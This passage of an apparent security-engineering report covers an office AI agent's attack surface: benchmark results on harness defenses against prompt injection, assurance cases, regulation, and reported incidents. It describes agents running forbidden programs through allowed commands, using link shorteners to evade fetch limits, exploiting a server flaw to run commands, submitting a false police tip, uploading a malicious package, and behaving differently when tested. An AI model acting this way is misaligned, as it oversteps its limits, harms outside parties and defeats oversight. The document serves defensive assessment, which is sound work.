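| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Distrust of project settings | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Automatic approval raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%, and did so in every harness. Sometimes it barely improved task success. In Gemini CLI, task success rose by 2.3 points, while attack success rose from 3.3% to 100%. When automatic approval was off, a second language model reviewed the requests, so the 29.2% doesn't show how well a human reviewer would do. The result matters for the office agent because five of its seven exits currently run without any review.

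Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks but lowered task success by 24.5 points. Almost all of that loss came from work that needed the network, such as downloading a software package. Read-only mode lowered task success by 34 points, mostly because the tasks required the agent to change something. These restrictions suit an agent that doesn't need the capability they remove.

The list of forbidden commands seems to have improved the agents' work, partly because a successful attack could spoil the result, for instance by copying a secret key into a report. The list did well against the attacks in these tasks, but it can block only commands that somebody thought to include. A list of allowed commands doesn't have that weakness, yet half the attack checks still succeeded with it on.

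Results also differ widely between products, which averages don't show. With limits on file paths, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. A team can't assume that a restriction works just because the harness has a setting for it.

Han (2026) points out in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that an attack success rate doesn't show whether the model declined to act or the harness blocked the action. In the read-only trials, attack success was only 8.3% without the restriction, so there was little for the harness to block. The office agent's team should record refusals by the harness separately, because the model's refusal rate may change with the next version.

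### Where the list stays open

An agent can sometimes cause a forbidden effect indirectly. In one of the trials by Zhu and colleagues, the harness rejected a forbidden program, and the agent then ran it through an allowed command. The office agent could write a harmful program into a project file that a colleague later runs outside the sandbox. Checks on the effect itself, such as a network connection or a changed file, are harder to evade than checks on a command's name, but they work only on computers the company controls.

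The harness can check only what the office agent sends to remote services, not the effects inside them. Some effects also occur after a tool has finished. In an audit of one harness, Zhang and colleagues found one that occurred about 25 seconds later and had no matching record.

Harm can also come from actions the rules allow. Dongol's definition accepts an injection that makes a calendar assistant send its user's calendar to a stranger, if the stranger could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. A text reply alone can also cause harm. If a false email leads the office agent to tell the employee that a customer has paid, the employee may ship the goods. The reply passes all seven checks in the table because they limit where data goes and what the agent changes, but don't test whether a statement is true.

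Finally, every rule about data depends on correct labels. Doshi and colleagues note that labels are a lot of work for people to write, and that labels inferred by software can be wrong. They propose that tool servers supply the labels, but the office agent's external server belongs to another firm, so that firm would be vouching for its own data. Labels on the company's own sources can be wrong too. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders shouldn't be labeled trusted, and neither should a project file into which the agent has copied a stranger's text.

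Labels can also get lost between agents, which is how the few successful attacks on CaMeL all worked in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. One agent treated a website's text as untrusted but included it in a message to a second agent, which took the whole message as its user's instructions. The researchers' improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, but on the 112 tasks it reduced task success by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL alone did.

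## Stating, judging and renewing the coverage claim

The office agent's team now has a list of interfaces, a hazard table, traced memory routes and an estimate of what its red team missed. A customer can't judge the work from these documents alone, so the team also has to state its conclusion, explain why the evidence supports it and say what could make it wrong. Makers of drones and medical devices do this with an assurance case.

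### Claims and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a requirement. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate that argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that the wind may be rougher higher up. Engineers could answer it with measurements from that height, or narrow the claim to low flights.

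In eliminative argumentation, which *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes, engineers build a case by finding defeaters and eliminating them. The office agent's team argues that outside data can enter only through the harness, that its engineers have read all the harness's code and settings, and that they listed every line that could let data in. This argument has at least three defeaters:

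- The harness may load a plug-in that nobody read. The team can check which files the running program opens.
- The engineers may have overlooked a line. Separate searches make this less likely but can't exclude it.
- A shell command may start a program that accepts connections from strangers. The agent has no sandbox yet, so the team can't eliminate this defeater and has to report it.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. The record should show who found it and in which version, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains and what should make the team reconsider. Dismissed defeaters should be recorded too, because a later change to the system can make one serious again. The researchers have tried their format on two systems but haven't yet tested it with users, so how much it helps reviewers is unknown.

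A more ambitious case would put a figure on the total risk. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often harmful event i happens in a year, and cᵢ is the harm it does each time. The sum is too low if the list of events is incomplete. Gutfraind and Bier consider a full list impractical for systems built on language models, particularly when adversaries adapt. The office agent's team therefore makes claims only about interfaces and deviations.

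### The office agent's claim and an overclaimed version

The team claims that its list contains every entry point and exit point within the boundary, and that its analysts considered every cell of the hazard table. These are the terms of both claims:

| Part of the claim | The team's statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Harness 3.1, with the model version, settings and tool descriptions of 1 December 2026 |
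| Boundary | The harness, its settings, the four kinds of stored data and the text exchanged with the external server; not the server's code, the model's training or the delivery of updates |
| Attacker | For the lists, anyone; for the red team's tests, an outsider who can send mail, publish a web page or run the external server |
| Kind of item | Entry points, exit points, and deviations formed from 11 guidewords and four properties |
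| Method | Two engineers listed the interfaces separately and found 15 between them. A third found the tool descriptions. A fourth found nothing new. Analysts then worked through the hazard table. |
| Result | Nine entry points, seven exit points and 63 paths, 45 of them without human approval; 48 routes through memory; 704 cells, of which 431 describe possible deviations, 236 don't apply and 37 are unresolved |
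| Residual doubt | The unresolved cells all concern the external server. A shell command could open a new entry point. The provider gives no access to the model's activations. About 5% of the red team's next successful attacks would be of a new kind. |

A sales department might turn this into the following, with the unsupported words in bold:

"We have **completely** mapped **the agent's** attack surface. **Independent** experts tested **every known** attack, and the agent is **proven secure** against **95% of threats**."

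| Words | Why the evidence doesn't support them |
|---|---|
| completely | The boundary leaves out the server's code, and 37 cells are unresolved |
| the agent's | The team examined one version with one group of settings |
| Independent | The engineers and the red team all work for the company |
| every known | The red team tried the attacks that its own members knew |
| proven | Tests can show that an attack works, but not that no attack does |
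| secure | The red team attacked the agent successfully 500 times |
| 95% of threats | The 5% is the chance that the red team's next successful attack would be of a new kind. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of attacks the agent resists. |

### Five questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can work through the claim in this order:

1. *What is the denominator?* The analysts considered 704 of 704 cells, but the team chose the four properties. If it had added destination as a fifth, the table would have 880 cells, and the same work would cover 80% of them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) contains a similar warning: a model that the company calls safer than its predecessor is one that scored better on tests someone built.
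2. *Who chose the categories, and when?* The red team could lower its 5% to 1% by ignoring which exit each attack misused. The reviewer should ask for a dated record of the definitions from before the tests.
3. *Did the team trace cross-layer paths?* The reviewer can pick one, such as a stranger's mail that becomes a memory entry and later supplies the recipient of a contract. The team should be able to show the code for each step. Separate lists for mail and memory aren't enough.
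4. *Did an independent team find anything new?* The third engineer did, which means that the first two shared a blind spot. They had looked for text that the external server returns after a call. The reviewer should ask what else arrives earlier, such as the general instructions that some servers send when a harness first connects. The fourth engineer's empty search is weaker evidence if that engineer used the same tools as the others.
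5. *Which cells did the team leave unresolved?* The 37 cells are only 5% of the table. But they all belong to the three flows to and from the external server, which have 132 cells, so 28% of the server's cells are unresolved. The reviewer should also sample the 236 cells that supposedly don't apply, because a hurried analyst may have put difficult ones there.

If the evidence includes tests of behaviour, the reviewer also has to consider whether the agent behaves the same way in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models behaved less safely in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a false purpose shifted results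 in the opposite direction from the true one. A reviewer can't assume that other tests also make agents look less safe than they are. The office agent's interface list doesn't have this problem because it comes from the code.

### Unknown hazards in road vehicles

Car makers also have to make a case about hazards that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, deals with driving functions that work as built but can't cope with a situation. For example, an automatic brake with no broken parts might fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

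The engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. When they know a scenario is hazardous, they improve the function or restrict its use, then test it again. To find unknown ones, they drive on public roads, run randomised simulations and investigate whatever goes wrong. They can't show that none remain, so they set a limit on the remaining risk, collect evidence that the risk is below it and keep monitoring the cars after sale. If the limit were one harmful event per million kilometres, about three million kilometres without such an event would support the claim that the rate is below the limit with 95% confidence, provided the test roads resemble the ones customers use.

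The office agent's team can adopt the four groups, the limit set in advance and the monitoring after release, but it has no good equivalent for distance driven. Low sun is no more common for cars with weak cameras, whereas an attacker who finds one mail that works can send it to every customer the same day. Publishing an attack can also make it more common, unlike finding a dangerous road scenario. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and car makers use a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks.

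Gutfraind and Bier recommend defending against adversaries with measures that don't depend on a list of events, such as barriers between users and sensitive data. A check at each of the office agent's exits is one such measure.

### What rules and guidance require

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". It doesn't require a complete list of a product's attack surface. The Act covers products that companies supply on the EU market, so it would apply to a firm that sold the office agent there, but probably not to one that built the agent only for its own staff.

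Several of the Act's duties would produce evidence for a coverage claim. The manufacturer has to document its risk assessment, keep it up to date and justify any security requirement that it considers inapplicable. It also has to describe how the software's components feed into one another, and cross-layer paths would fit naturally in that description. Finally, it must list the software components, including at least the top-level dependencies. Because that list covers only components, it wouldn't include the external server's tool descriptions.

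A company that overstates its coverage in reply to an authority's request could be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can reach 5 million euros or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even to products already on sale, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. For high-risk AI systems, meeting the Act's requirements can count towards the cybersecurity requirement of the EU's AI Act. A further provision linking the two laws took effect on 2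 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. One control requires developers to review the attack surface, including new routes of attack created by design changes. Another requires them to reduce it to a threshold that the organisation sets. Neither control defines when a list of the attack surface is complete. In 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

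OWASP's older guide to attack surface analysis is closer to the team's task than its top ten risks for agents, because it defines the surface as all the paths for data and commands into and out of an application, the valuable data, and the code that protects those paths and that data. When there are many entry points, however, the guide suggests sorting them into types and reviewing a few of each. This is a sensible way to save time, but a team that does it can't claim to have examined every interface.

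### Events that end the claim

The claim holds only for one version, so the team should decide in advance which changes will reopen it.

| Event | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All tests of the agent's behaviour, and the interface list if the harness changes too |
| New tool, such as the calendar | One entry point, one exit point, 17 paths and 88 cells |
| Changed tool description | A reading of the new text and the 44 cells for that flow |
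| Changed memory format or retrieval rule | The 48 routes through memory and the 88 cells for writing and retrieval |
| Changed settings | The count of paths without approval, which rises from 45 to 54 if someone turns off approval for mail |
| New operator or software at the external server | The server's 132 cells |
| Incident or newly published attack | The assumption that failed, and everything else that relies on it |

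The harness can detect some of these events. For example, it could store a hash of each tool description and block any tool whose description has changed until someone has read the new text. It can't detect a change inside the external server that doesn't alter the description, so the claim also needs an expiry date. Choosing that date is a matter of judgement.

EU law has a similar idea in the Cyber Resilience Act's "substantial modification", a change after sale that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The Act's preamble says that new features typically broaden the attack surface, and gives a new input element as a possible example (Springlex, 2024). The calendar tool could qualify, since it lets in text from strangers' invitations. The European Commission issued guidance in July 2026 that covers the term's meaning, but the risk consultancy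 Thomas Murray (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases that tested this kind of assumption. Nobody was attacking the models. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and considers their real-world impact minimal.

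In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that it was never forwarded.

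The five prohibitions were an incomplete list of harmful actions, and the office agent's rule for requested web addresses also has a gap. The rule blocks private data in the address, but the false tip contained none, so the rule would allow the tip on any site whose form sends its contents as part of the address.

Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Turning off access is safer than adding a sixth prohibition because it removes the exit altogether.

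In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. If the office agent's harness checked only the first address, it could approve a short link without examining where the link leads.

The most serious example for the office agent's team involves a university's server, where Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. The office agent's team had rated the damage potential of requested web addresses at no more than 4, and that of shell commands at 10. If a web request can run commands on someone else's computer, the 4 is too low, and nobody reviews that exit.

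A boundary can also be wrong from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had given them access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a later review of the company's sandboxes. The review found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none compromised an outside system.

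If the office agent's team runs shell commands in a sandbox, the team should therefore attempt a forbidden connection from inside it before each round of tests and after every change to the settings.
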